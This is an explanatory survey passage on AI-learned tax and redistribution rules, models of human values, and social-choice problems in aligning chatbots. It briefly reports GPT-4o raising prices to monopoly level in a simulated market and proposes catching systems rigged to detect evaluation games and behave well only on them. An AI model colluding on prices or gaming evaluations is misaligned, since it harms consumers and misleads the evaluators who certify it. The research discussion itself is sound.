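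The experiment was a weak test of the simulated result for other reasons too. The researchers turned off trading because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough. Trading was how one worker's tax affected another's income, and that effect was the main reason the learned tax had beaten the formula in the simulation. They also removed the cost of moving and gathering, and divided the income brackets by three because people earned less than the simulated workers. The learned schedule had the same rates in every game, whereas the planner in the simulation could change them each year. This fixed schedule had been competitive with the formula in simulation, so the tie in the experiment with people may simply have reproduced that result.

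Some people also blocked others' access to wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. The researchers suggest this happened partly because players could not trade, which would have made them useful to each other as suppliers and customers. Tacchetti and colleagues call the results with people "somewhat equivocal" and note that the experiment appeared only in the earlier version of the paper.

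### Language models as taxpayers

The workers in *The AI Economist* weigh only coins and effort, while those in *LLM Economist* also have opinions. Its 100 workers are copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. Each has a skill level drawn from US census data and a persona, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees high taxes as punishment for success. Workers choose how many hours to work each week, from 0 to 100. A planner based on the same model reads a summary of past results, including the best tax so far, then can change the rate in each bracket by up to 20 percentage points. The model's weights stay fixed during a run, so the workers and planner adapt only through the results the program adds to their prompts.

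The score is the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by that worker's pre-tax income. A gain in utility for someone who earns $20,000 therefore counts ten times as much as the same gain for someone who earns $200,000.

The abstract states that the learned taxes improve welfare relative to solutions based on Saez's work, but the experiments show the reverse. In a test with the seven US tax brackets, the learned schedule scored 93 per cent above the actual US rates, while a schedule the researchers found by trying small changes to the learned one scored 114 per cent above them. In a second test, with three brackets, Saez's formula also did better than the learned schedule. Both alternatives had an advantage, because the researchers started from the learned schedule and improved it. The tests show that the language model's taxes could be improved, but not that an economist starting from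 nothing would have done better.

The gain of 93 per cent is also hard to interpret. In the seven-bracket test, the language model judges whether each worker is satisfied with the tax, and an unsatisfied worker loses utility. The researchers set the penalty so that a mismatch of one tax bracket would halve a worker's utility. Removing that penalty would raise the worker's utility by 100 per cent, even if nobody worked or earned any differently. Much of the improvement could therefore come from personas declaring themselves satisfied. In one example, an entrepreneur accepts the tax because he keeps 68 per cent of his next dollar and his target was 65 per cent. Real entrepreneurs may not have such a target, or may raise it once they reach it.

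In another version, the workers vote each year on who sets the tax. In a society of three, two workers repeatedly elected each other and kept the third's utility about 25 per cent below their own. With 100 workers, the leader changed almost every year. Welfare jumped when a good policy won and drifted when a poor one did.

The researchers claim that voting stabilises results, but the frequent changes of leader and the swings in welfare do not suggest stability. They also claim that voting mitigates the Lucas critique, the objection that behaviour observed under one policy may change under another. Voting does not answer this objection, because it changes who writes the rule without providing any evidence of how people would respond to it. For example, if the language model is wrong about how an entrepreneur reacts to a 50 per cent tax, an election will not correct the error.

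A convincing test would compare the simulated workers' responses to a tax change with those of real people after a similar change. The experiments include no such comparison and had no human participants. The census data made the workers' starting incomes realistic, but data on incomes at one moment can't show how they would change in response to a tax. During the main run, the distribution of income before tax hardly changed, although the planner kept revising the rates. The simulation therefore provides little information about the response that concerned Lucas.

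### Redistribution rules trained on votes

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), a Google DeepMind paper, uses real people's preferences as the planner's objective. It uses a game with four players, one of whom is usually richer than the others. In each of ten rounds, players receive coins and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule then divides it among the players.

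Suppose the rich player receives 10 coins and contributes 5, while each of the three poor players receives 2 and contributes both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Koster and colleagues compared splitting the fund equally, in proportion to the number of coins each player contributed, and in proportion to the fraction of their coins each player contributed. Under the last rule, called endowment-adjusted, a poor player who gives everything receives twice as much as a rich player who gives half.

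| Rule | Paid to rich player | Paid to each poor player | Rich player's total | Each poor player's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| Proportional | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| Endowment-adjusted | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |

The rich player's total includes the 5 coins she kept. If she had contributed nothing, she would have finished with 12.4 coins under the equal rule and 10 under each of the others. She therefore gains from contributing only under the proportional rule, which leaves the poor players with the least. The endowment-adjusted rule is best for the poor players in this round but gives the rich player a reason to stop contributing, which would leave less to share. In an experiment with 756 people, poorer players learned to contribute more under the endowment-adjusted rule, but the rich player's contributions did not rise.

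To find a more popular rule, Koster and colleagues first recorded how people played and voted. Training with people at every step would have been too slow and expensive, so they trained neural networks to imitate the players, then trained a planner to win as many of the imitators' votes as possible. They tested the planner's rule on new people, added the new data, and repeated the process.

In the final tests, each group played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, in varying order, then voted on which to use for four more paid rounds. A rule chosen by three of the four players had a 75 per cent chance of being used. Each vote raised a rule's chance by the same amount, so players had no reason to vote against their preference.

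| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule (%) |
|---|---|
| Equal rule | 66.1 |
| Proportional rule | 60.8 |
| Endowment-adjusted rule | 54.5 |
| Planner trained on purely self-interested players | 57.2 |
| Human planners | 63.3 |

The AI's rule resembled the endowment-adjusted one in compensating players who started with fewer coins, but it penalised free riding harshly by returning almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. It lost its advantage over the endowment-adjusted rule in the most unequal groups, where it won 47.4 per cent of the votes. That difference from 50 per cent could be due to chance.

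Training the planner on human data helped when players started with unequal amounts. The planner trained on self-interested players learned to pay most of the fund to the three poor players, who could outvote the rich one. When real people played under this rule, the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. When all the players started with the same amount, the two planners' rules were about equally popular, so assuming self-interest was good enough in that case.

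The human planners were 61 former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They lost to the AI planner, even though they could remember what players had done in earlier rounds and it could not. This was apparently because they rewarded poor players too little for generous contributions and hesitated to give the rich player a low payment. Koster and colleagues tested them at only one level of inequality, and the AI had learned from far more games than they had. People who design benefits or taxes for a living might also do better than players with an hour's practice.

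Leaving out memory made the rule easier to explain, because each payment depended only on what everyone had contributed in that round. Koster and colleagues could draw the whole rule as a map, with the rich player's contribution on one axis and the poor players' on the other. A taxpayer would find it harder to check the schedules in *The AI Economist*, which a neural network revised each year.

### Modelling people under a rule they have never met

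Imitating people leads to a circular form of the Lucas critique, because the planner needs to predict how people will behave under its new rule before anyone has played under it. If the recorded players faced only an equal split, the records don't show how people act when those who contribute less than half receive nothing. The simulated players' behavior under such a rule is then a guess, and the planner may learn to exploit their errors instead of finding a rule that people like.

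HCMD-zero deals with this by gathering new data after each small change to the rule. As Tacchetti and colleagues describe it, the researchers began with a rule that divided the fund at random. People played two games under it and voted for the one they preferred. The games differed by chance, so the votes gave some information about what people liked. The researchers trained models on this data to imitate the players, used those models to train a slightly better rule, and tested that rule with new people. After about seven cycles, the rule was more popular than strong alternatives designed by humans. Researchers using this method don't need to design good rival rules first, and because each new rule is close to the previous one, the models only have to predict behavior in games similar to those they were trained on.

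The cycle is easy to repeat when a game takes half an hour, but for an income tax, each cycle would require new legislation and perhaps years of waiting while people changed their jobs, working hours and savings. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest starting from the rule that theory recommends, which might reduce the number of cycles. In another study they describe, the whole two-level process took place in simulation. The resulting rule encouraged contributions among simulated players, and also among people playing for money under similar conditions.

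A designer can predict how people will respond to a new rule by imitating their past behaviour, or by inferring what they want and calculating how they would pursue it under that rule. Both approaches can fail in conditions unlike those in which researchers gathered the data. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of the telephone, which became worth having once enough other people had one. A model trained to imitate behaviour from the early years would miss the sudden rise in ownership. A model based on people's aims could in principle predict it, but many different aims may fit the same recorded behaviour and lead to different predictions about the new rule.

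People may also try to influence what the planner learns. If the rich players in the redistribution game know that their choices will train the next rule, they could refuse to contribute whenever their payments fall even slightly. The imitators would copy this, and the planner would learn that it must treat rich players generously to keep the fund from running out. The rich players would lose a few coins during data collection but gain afterwards from a rule that favors them. Paying them well for each round would not remove this incentive if they expected to live under the final rule.

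A finished rule may also be vulnerable. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that somebody could probably train a player to disrupt a learned mechanism. Some of the auctions in the previous section have been proven to leave bidders no way to gain by lying, but a planner trained on ordinary players' votes has been exposed only to the tricks those players tried. Before people use a rule, other programs could be trained to attack it, much as the simulated workers in *The AI Economist* learned to shift their income between years. This could reveal weaknesses but would not prove that there are no others.

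### From games to tax systems

Learned rules have worked best with people when the test closely resembled the training. Koster and colleagues trained their rule on simulated players that imitated people who had played the same game, and the people who later voted on the rule were new recruits from the same kind of online platform. In the tax experiment, people played a different game from the simulated workers used in training, and the learned tax lost most of its advantage.

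Contributions in the redistribution game were voluntary, whereas an income tax is compulsory. The rich player could refuse to contribute, so a rule that took too much from her would do badly. A taxpayer can work less, hide income or move away, but each of these has drawbacks for her, so a majority may be able to take more from her before revenue falls. A rule that won votes in the game might therefore be fairer to the rich player than the rule the same planner would learn for a compulsory tax.

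The experiment also differed from a real reform in its timescale. The players played under a rule for ten rounds and voted immediately afterward. They had no savings, children or careers to plan for, and nobody had promised them anything under the old rule. In a real reform, people who bought a house or chose a profession because of existing taxes may object to a new system even if they would have preferred it before making those choices.

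Researchers have also applied the tax-learning method to the Covid-19 pandemic. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a later version of *The AI Economist* that modelled both the spread of the disease and the jobs lost to lockdowns. It reproduced governments' strong early restrictions and their later relaxation, and it proposed a policy that was supposed to limit deaths without excessive unemployment. Those benefits are the model's prediction, and nobody could rerun the pandemic to check them. A learned tax schedule is easier to check, because a government could try it in one region or for a limited period and compare the result with the forecast.

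## What a model of human values contains

The planners in the previous section maximised votes or a welfare formula, which are both stand-ins for what people care about. A system meant to act on people's values needs a fuller record of them, but researchers disagree about what that record should contain. The disagreement is clearest when a person's behaviour conflicts with their wishes.

### A person who can't stop scrolling

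Suppose Maya opens a video app at 11 p.m., intending to watch for ten minutes, and is still watching at 1 a.m. She has done this on 25 of the past 30 nights, and the next morning each time she wishes she hadn't.

| Term | Meaning | In Maya's case |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | What someone does when they could do something else | She swipes to the next video |
| Preference | A ranking of one option above another | At 1 a.m. she ranks a video above sleep, and at 8 a.m. she ranks sleep above the video |
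| Value | Something a person wants to live by for its own sake | Being patient and attentive with her daughter at breakfast |
| Norm | A rule that a group expects its members to follow and enforces | Her family objects to phones at the dinner table |
| Reason | A consideration that counts for or against doing something | She has to get up at six |

A company that records only Maya's swipes knows what she chooses. It can conclude that she prefers videos to sleep only by ignoring what she thinks at 8 a.m., and that she values the videos only by ignoring why she watches them. Having to get up at six is a reason not to scroll, even on nights when she ignores it. No norm forbids scrolling alone in bed, so the absence of criticism doesn't show that she is living as she wants to. Her regret isn't conclusive either, since she may enjoy the videos and feel bad only because other people look down on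 them.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which argues for aligning AI systems and institutions with people's values at the same time, describes how this information gets lost. The platform reduces a user's wish for meaningful connection to a count of daily active users, which is then reduced to advertising views and finally to quarterly revenue.

### Inferring utility from choices

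Most economic models represent what a person wants as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that the person chooses the outcome with the highest one. The modeller picks a formula with unknown weights and finds the weights that best reproduce the person's choices. Utility needn't be selfish. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula that includes concern about inequality. For two people, it is

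*U* = *x* − *α* × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *β* × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

where *x* is the person's own money and *y* is the other person's. The weight *α*, often called envy, is how much the person minds having less than the other. The weight *β*, often called guilt, is how much they mind having more.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a way to split $10 with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, they split it that way, and if not, both get nothing. Suppose the offer is $2, leaving $8 for the proposer. Accepting gives the responder a utility of 2 − 6*α* and rejecting gives 0, so a responder whose *α* is above one third rejects the offer. With an *α* of 0.5, the smallest acceptable offer is $2.50.

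The same formula applies to the proposer. Each extra dollar the proposer offers costs them a dollar but narrows the gap between the players by two dollars. A proposer whose *β* is above 0.5 therefore prefers an equal split, while one with a lower *β* offers as little as the responder will accept.

A preference model can represent any consistent ranking, and it can be estimated from only people's choices and the options they had. Two estimated weights are enough to predict a person's behaviour in games they have never played. But the formula can't show why a responder rejected an offer of $2. She may dislike inequality, want to punish a proposer who broke a norm, or have misunderstood the rules, and in each case the modeller will estimate a higher *α*.

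Edelman and colleagues consider this the main failing of preference models, because the estimate reflects addiction, social pressure and passing impulses as well as a person's values. In reply, some economists exclude choices made under conditions such as addiction, while others try to work out what people would choose if they were fully informed. Edelman and colleagues answer that somebody must still decide which conditions disqualify a choice, and that a ranking of options provides no basis for deciding. For example, an economist might discard the choices Maya makes after midnight, but that decision would depend on his existing belief that tired people choose badly.

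### Estimating the preferences of an AI system

Evaluators could apply the same method to AI systems. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose that before a company lets an AI system set prices or allocate benefits, evaluators have it play games for which there are decades of human data, estimate its utility function, and compare the weights in that function with human ones.

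In one trial, GPT-4o played the ultimatum game, a trust game and a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move in turn. It played 50 sessions of 18 scenarios each and stated what it expected the other player to do.

| Weight | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Envy | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Kantian concern | About 0 | 0.10 |

Kantian concern is the weight a player gives to what would happen if everyone acted as they do. In the common pool from the first section, two players each have 10 coins. A player who contributes while the other keeps their coins ends with 7.5, but would have 15 if both contributed. With a Kantian weight of *κ*, contributing is worth 7.5(1 − *κ*) + 15*κ*, and keeping is worth 10. The player contributes if *κ* is above one third, so the human average of 0.10 would not be enough by itself to make them contribute.

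In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a guilt weight of 0.67 would make GPT-4o split the $10 equally, while the human figure of 0.24 is too low to produce an equal split. But Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's choices hardly changed when the payoffs did, and they call such assistants "nice but naïve". This makes the 0.67 hard to interpret, because a guilt weight is meant to measure the rate at which a player trades money for equality, and a program that cooperates whatever the payoffs would also appear to have a high one.

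The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on a few hundred examples calculated from a utility formula. They trained one version to be self-interested and another to combine self-interest with Kantian concern. When they estimated the weights again, both versions had moved towards the intended formula. The Kantian version also improved on tests unrelated to the games. Its score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) rose from 0.22 to 0.84, and its accuracy on a set of questions about discrimination rose from 0.72 to 0.97. It made up facts as often as before.

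In a simulated market, two sellers were told not to undermine profits. Ordinary GPT-4o gradually raised its prices to the monopoly level and sometimes above it. The self-interested version settled at the monopoly price, while the Kantian version resisted stable collusion.

Chen and colleagues accept that a set of weights is useful only if it predicts behaviour outside the games used to estimate it, and these tests are a first check of that. But the training examples also contained written reasoning, so some of the gains may have come from practice in moral reasoning. The researchers report similar starting behaviour in other leading models, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, so evaluators would have to repeat the estimates for current models.

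Chen and colleagues propose a certificate that would cover one version of a model with particular instructions, tools and tasks, and would lapse when any of these changed. If a certified system later caused harm, courts would presume that its developer had not been negligent unless someone proved otherwise. A company might try to cheat by adding software that recognises famous games and plays them fairly. Chen and colleagues would vary the games' payoffs and wording to catch this, and would penalise it as regulators penalise car makers whose engines detect an emissions test.

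### Wants and mistakes

An estimate of someone's utility always rests on an assumption about how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that without such an assumption, behaviour can't reveal what a person wants. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which contains everything she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. Her behaviour *π* is then

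*p*(*R*) = *π*

An observer sees only *π* and has to work out both *p* and *R*. At least four pairs fit Maya's behaviour perfectly.

| What Maya wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Sleep, on most nights | Imperfectly, because she finds it hard to stop when she is tired |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly what she does | Perfectly backwards, always picking the worst option |
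| Nothing | By fixed habits that no want could change |

All four predict every swipe she will ever make, so watching her for longer won't help tell them apart. An assistant acting on the first would lock the app at midnight, while one acting on the second would find her more videos. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that when the true reward function is unknown, whatever an assistant does will, for some reward function, fall short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

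Scientists who have several explanations for the same data usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation of Maya must contain enough information to reproduce what she does. A program with that information needs only another line or two to add that she wants to do exactly what she does, or that she wants nothing at all. These absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest. The sensible explanation must also specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine.

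Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't even tell us whether Maya wants sleep or wants to avoid it. She would behave the same way if she wanted the opposite of everything in the sensible explanation and planned as if her wants were reversed. A program for that version is barely longer, because it needs only two extra minus signs.

Researchers often assume instead that people make random errors, choosing each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. Maya scrolled on 25 nights and stopped on 5, so this method would estimate the utility of scrolling to be ln(25/5), or about 1.6 units, higher than that of stopping. If she makes the same mistake every night, the method interprets it as a strong preference.

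Some alignment researchers reply that the same argument would rule out discovering physical laws. One could "explain" any set of physical observations with a list of everything that happened and a law that does nothing, yet physicists do discover laws. If wants and flawed planning really produce Maya's behaviour, the shortest program that reproduces a lifetime of her behaviour may work by calculating those wants and that planning. The sensible explanation would then be about as simple as the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann offer only qualitative arguments that the sensible explanation is more complex, and they call this part a conjecture. But the reply doesn't rule out the backwards version of Maya. It also depends on people having something like a reward function in their heads, which other researchers doubt.

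Armstrong and Mindermann themselves see "no reason for despair". People judge one another's mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. A modeller could build in a few of these assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative. One might be that what a person says after a night's sleep is better evidence of her values than what she does at 1 a.m. Asking Maya wouldn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour, and somebody must still decide how far to trust it. The choice of assumptions is likely to be disputed, because judgments about what is rational differ between cultures and individuals, and a person may change her mind when somebody argues with her.

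### Values as what people pay attention to

Supporters of "thick" models choose their assumptions openly. These assumptions restrict what can count as a value, much as a grammar restricts what counts as a sentence without dictating what anyone says. A rule might require that a value be part of living well rather than a means to something else, or that it improve on a value the person held before.

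Edelman and colleagues argue that written principles are too loose without such restrictions. If a student asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam, the system could follow an instruction to be helpful by giving the answers, by refusing so that the student learns, or by explaining the ideas without answering.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) present the most developed thick model. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might look for a place that is open and is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects something she wants to honour. They record a value as a short list of what a person attends to when choosing by it. Maya's list might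 include signs that her daughter wants to talk and moments when she can listen without hurrying.

They then combine many people's values in a "moral graph", which they build in four steps.

1. Each participant picks a difficult request to a chatbot. One comes from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, another from a parent whose son won't do his homework.
2. A language model asks the participant what the chatbot should consider. If he answers with a slogan, it asks what good thing lies behind it, when he has lived by it, or whom he admires for doing so.
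3. The language model removes criteria that are merely instrumental and puts the rest on a "values card", which the participant can edit.
4. Participants read stories, also written by the language model, about someone who moves from one value to another. If most of them agree that the person became wiser, the graph gains an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation.

The researchers rank the values using PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. If people judge value A wiser than B, and C wiser than A, then A's advantage over B also raises C's score.

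Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop in which the judgments contradicted one another. About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought their own value was placed fairly. Participants also rated the process higher than a rival method in which people vote on one another's written statements.

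The researchers also tested whether the graph could identify relevant experience without anyone naming experts in advance. In 60 conversations, participants said that they had had or considered an abortion, and the value they expressed most often was "informed autonomy". As more people's judgments came in, that value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is promising, but it concerns one value on one topic, and the value came up in only about 13 of those conversations.

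Participants approved a value for their chosen request 38 per cent of the time, whether the value came from that request or a different one. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalise to new situations, but the values may also have been broad enough to suit almost anything.

The stories are another weakness. The researchers had GPT-4 write them so that each change of value looked like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants. Showing other participants a story in which the change goes in the opposite direction would test how much of the agreement comes from the writing. The researchers also had not yet trained an AI system on the graph, so the study provides no evidence that such a system would behave better.

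The interviews may leave out what people disagree about. A participant who began with "abortion is murder" could finish with a card about helping the girl find mentors with more life experience. He may sincerely care about that, but the card omits his original claim about what people owe to a fetus. Klingefjord and colleagues reply that participants whose first messages sounded ideological were just as likely as others to say that their card expressed what they cared about. That shows the cards captured something important to them, but the cards may still have left out other things that mattered to them.

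Thick models also lack formal proofs like the one for the second-price auction. In *Modeling Socially Embedded Agents & AI*, another version of the working draft on thick models, Edelman and Zhi-Xuan warn that people can often use a theory without such proofs to argue both for and against the same design. They hope thick models will eventually support similar proofs.

*Full-Stack Alignment* extends the approach from chatbots to markets and governments. In one proposal, an intermediary negotiates for thousands of consumers and pays companies according to how much they improve customers' lives, as judged by the customers' own values. Maya's video app would then earn more if she were glad in the morning that she had used it. The company behind the app would also have a reason to influence what she reported, and Edelman and colleagues list resistance to manipulation among the unsolved problems.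 They describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

### What a community would punish

Other models start from the group. Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast treat social order as an equilibrium in which ordinary people punish the same conduct. Punishment can include criticism, mockery and refusing to do business with someone. People therefore need a shared way of deciding which conduct to punish. A small group can decide by talking, but a large society needs courts, legislatures or other recognised bodies, which Hadfield and Weingast call classification institutions.

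Hadfield uses "normative competence" to mean the ability to notice sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them, and adjust. An AI agent with this ability wouldn't need a complete rulebook. Suppose it chooses suppliers for a large retailer and learns that one may not have paid its taxes. To decide whether to drop the supplier, it would have to distinguish an accusation on social media from a court ruling, and predict what the community expects of a business in each case.

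An evaluator can measure competence by comparing an agent's results with those of an agent that knew the community's rules from the start. Some shortfall may be unavoidable, because occasionally the only way to discover a rule is to break it. A competent agent may still be non-compliant, since an agent that is good at predicting punishment may also be good at breaking rules without being punished. To measure compliance, the evaluator would count all the agent's violations, including any that would go unpunished, and subtract the number expected of an ordinary member.

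Supporters of this approach also want institutions that AI agents can consult. Certificates and reputation records could show whom an agent can trust. Proposed bodies made up of citizens' assemblies, experts and juries would write standards, classify examples, and answer agents' questions as they arise. A retailers' association could use such a body to establish that its members' purchasing agents should ignore politicians' requests to stop buying from a critic's company.

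Norm-based models can represent shared rules and people's roles, and can track changes in both. They need records of official rulings and of what people approve and punish. Edelman and colleagues describe a related method that treats collective behaviour as a likely norm when individual desires don't explain it. These methods don't help much with Maya, who breaks no norm by scrolling in bed. If her friends expected instant replies at midnight, the norm would even support her using her phone.

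A community can also punish the wrong things. In a slave-owning society, an agent with perfect normative competence would learn to return people who had escaped. Supporters can reply that they have democracies in mind, where members control the institutions that classify conduct and can change the rules without losing social order. Americans once accepted businesses that refused customers because of their race, and the law now forbids it. A competent agent would follow such a change once it had happened. But people who start a change do so before the community agrees with them, and a model built from sanctions would represent them only as offenders and leave out their reasons.

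### What everyone could accept

Contractualist models evaluate a rule by whether the people it affects could agree to it. Edelman and colleagues class these as thick models and describe one version, resource-rational contractualism, for agents with limited time and computing power. Such an agent could simulate a negotiation and adopt the terms the parties would probably reach. It could also consider what would happen if everyone reasoned as it does, which is the idea behind the Kantian weight in Chen and colleagues' games.

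Their example is an AI moderator that enforces a ban on slurs and removes members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed as a mark of identity. A contractualist moderator would ask whether it could justify the ban to those members. They could object that a rule meant to protect them was silencing them, so the moderator would probably make an exception.

This approach can represent reasons and handle cases that have no precedent. To use it, a modeller must know who is affected, what each party stands to gain or lose, and what happens if they don't agree. Edelman and colleagues present it as a direction for research, and they leave open, among other questions, how to translate ordinary written rules into a form such a system can reason about.

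The result can depend heavily on what happens without an agreement. Suppose Maya values having the videos stop at midnight at $3 a month, and stopping them costs the company $1 in advertising. If she would otherwise delete the app and cost the company $5, it will accept the midnight stop. If she would otherwise keep scrolling, the company has no reason to give up the $1 unless she pays for the stop, even though her interest in sleep is the same.

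An agreement people would reach under unequal conditions therefore seems a poor guide to what is fair. Some contractualists avoid this problem by asking which rules nobody could reasonably reject, whatever their bargaining power. Maya could reasonably reject a design that keeps her awake for the sake of $1, and the company would struggle to object as seriously to a midnight stop. But the modeller then has to decide which complaints are reasonable, which is another normative assumption that behavioural data can't supply.

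## Combining values that conflict

People's values conflict, so an accurate model of each person's values would not settle what a group should do. The problem remains even when only money is at stake and the forecasts are perfect.

### One forecast, three winners

Suppose a simulation predicts, without error, what two people will earn under each of three policies, in thousands of dollars.

| Policy | Incomes | Total income | Sum of logarithms | Equality × productivity |
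|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 90 | 100 | 6.80 | 20 |
| B | 30 and 50 | 80 | 7.31 | 60 |
| C | 35 and 35 | 70 | 7.11 | 70 |

Policy A has the highest total. Policy B has the highest sum of logarithms. The logarithm of an income rises by the same amount each time the income doubles, so an extra $1,000 adds more to the sum if it goes to the poorer person. Policy C has the highest equality times productivity, the objective used in *The AI Economist*. For two people, the Gini index is the gap between their incomes divided by twice the total, which is 80/200 or 0.4 under policy A. The index can't exceed 0.5 for two people, so the formula doubles it to 0.8. Equality is 1 minus 0.8, or 0.2, and multiplying by the total of 100 gives 20. The same steps give 0.75 × 80 = 60 for policy B and 1 × 70 = 70 for policy C.

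With two people, this last score equals twice the poorer person's income. In larger groups, it gives more weight to poorer people's incomes, and an extra dollar for the richest person does not raise it. Choosing it as the planner's objective therefore means adopting one position in a long-running debate about inequality.

The forecast is already perfect, so better forecasting can't resolve the conflict. The poorer person prefers C to B and B to A, and the richer person has the opposite order, so a vote between them would tie on every pair.

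### Condorcet's cycle and Arrow's theorem

With more voters, a majority vote is possible, but it does not always remove the need to choose a formula. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Condorcet found that majorities can contradict themselves. Suppose three council members are deciding how to spend the revenue from a toll.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
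| Member 1 | Buses | Trains | Rebates |
| Member 2 | Trains | Rebates | Buses |
| Member 3 | Rebates | Buses | Trains |

Buses beat trains, trains beat rebates, and rebates beat buses, each by two votes to one. If the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the chair decides the outcome by setting the order of voting.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could do better. He considered rules that turn individual rankings of at least three options into a group ranking, and he set four conditions:

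1. The rule works whatever rankings people have.
2. The group ranking is consistent, so if X is above Y and Y is above Z, X is above Z.
3. If everybody prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
4. The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets all four. In a dictatorship, the group prefers whatever one particular person prefers, regardless of everyone else.

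Majority voting fails the consistency condition. The Borda count, in which a voter gives two points to her first choice out of three and one point to her second, fails the last condition. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although a majority likes blue best. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two, so the group's choice between red and blue depends on whether green is available.

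The Borda count can also reward lying. In the colour example, if one supporter of blue falsely ranks green above red, red drops to 6 points and ties with blue. If two do so, blue wins. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that any rule other than a dictatorship can reward lying if it picks a single winner without using chance, at least three options can win, and voters may rank the options in any order.

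### Ways around the theorems

Each theorem rules out a particular combination of conditions, and a designer can avoid the impossibility by giving one up. Neither theorem shows that cycles are common, that most voters could benefit from lying, or that every collective decision is arbitrary. Voters who want to manipulate a result also need a good idea of how others will vote.

One option is to use a rule that works only when people's preferences follow a certain pattern. Suppose five voters want tolls of $5, $7, $9, $15 and $15, and each likes a toll less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. The middle favourite, $9, then beats every other toll in a majority vote, and cycles can't occur. A voter who wants $15 can't raise the result by claiming to want $50, because the middle value stays at $9. Both theorems assume the rule must work for all possible rankings, so they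 don't apply here. But if the council must choose the toll and its exemptions together, voters' preferences may no longer fit on a single scale, and cycles can return.

Another way to resolve the conflict is to choose by lottery. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), which studies rules for AI systems that serve people with different preferences, uses random dictatorship as its main example of a rule under which nobody gains by lying. The rule picks one voter at random and adopts that voter's first choice, so an option that almost everyone hates can win. *Jackpot!* favours a maximal lottery, which sets the probabilities so that no alternative would be expected to beat the lottery in a majority vote. In the council's case, buses, trains and rebates would each have a one-in-three chance, though a council might reasonably object to deciding its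 transport budget by chance.

Arrow's rules also use only rankings, so they ignore how much a policy benefits each person. The three formulas in the income example use that information, and each satisfies the rest of his conditions. A designer who can compare gains between people therefore has several acceptable rules to choose from, rather than none.

The economist John Harsanyi narrowed that choice in 1955. Under his theorem, as stated in *The Sign Estimator* (2025), society must maximise the sum of individual utilities if three conditions hold: individuals and society both choose consistently between risky prospects, society treats everyone alike, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. The theorem doesn't decide between policies A and B, because A wins if utility is income and B wins if it is the logarithm of income. People who care about how a total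 is shared out can also deny that society should treat risk as an individual does.

Adding utilities also requires a common scale. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten wouldn't change his choices, but it would give his preferences ten times as much weight in the sum. Dollars provide a common scale for incomes, but faith, privacy and views on abortion have no obvious equivalent.

### Training a chatbot as an election

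Developers of chatbots face the same problem, though they rarely describe their solution as a vote. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developers pool the comparisons and fit a score *u* for every answer, assuming random errors of the same kind as in the estimate of Maya's preferences:

*P*(*a* beats *b*) = exp(*u*(*a*)) / (exp(*u*(*a*)) + exp(*u*(*b*)))

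They then train the chatbot to give answers with high scores. The formula does not account for who made each comparison. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that with enough comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, the scores rank the answers by Borda count, which here is the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others.

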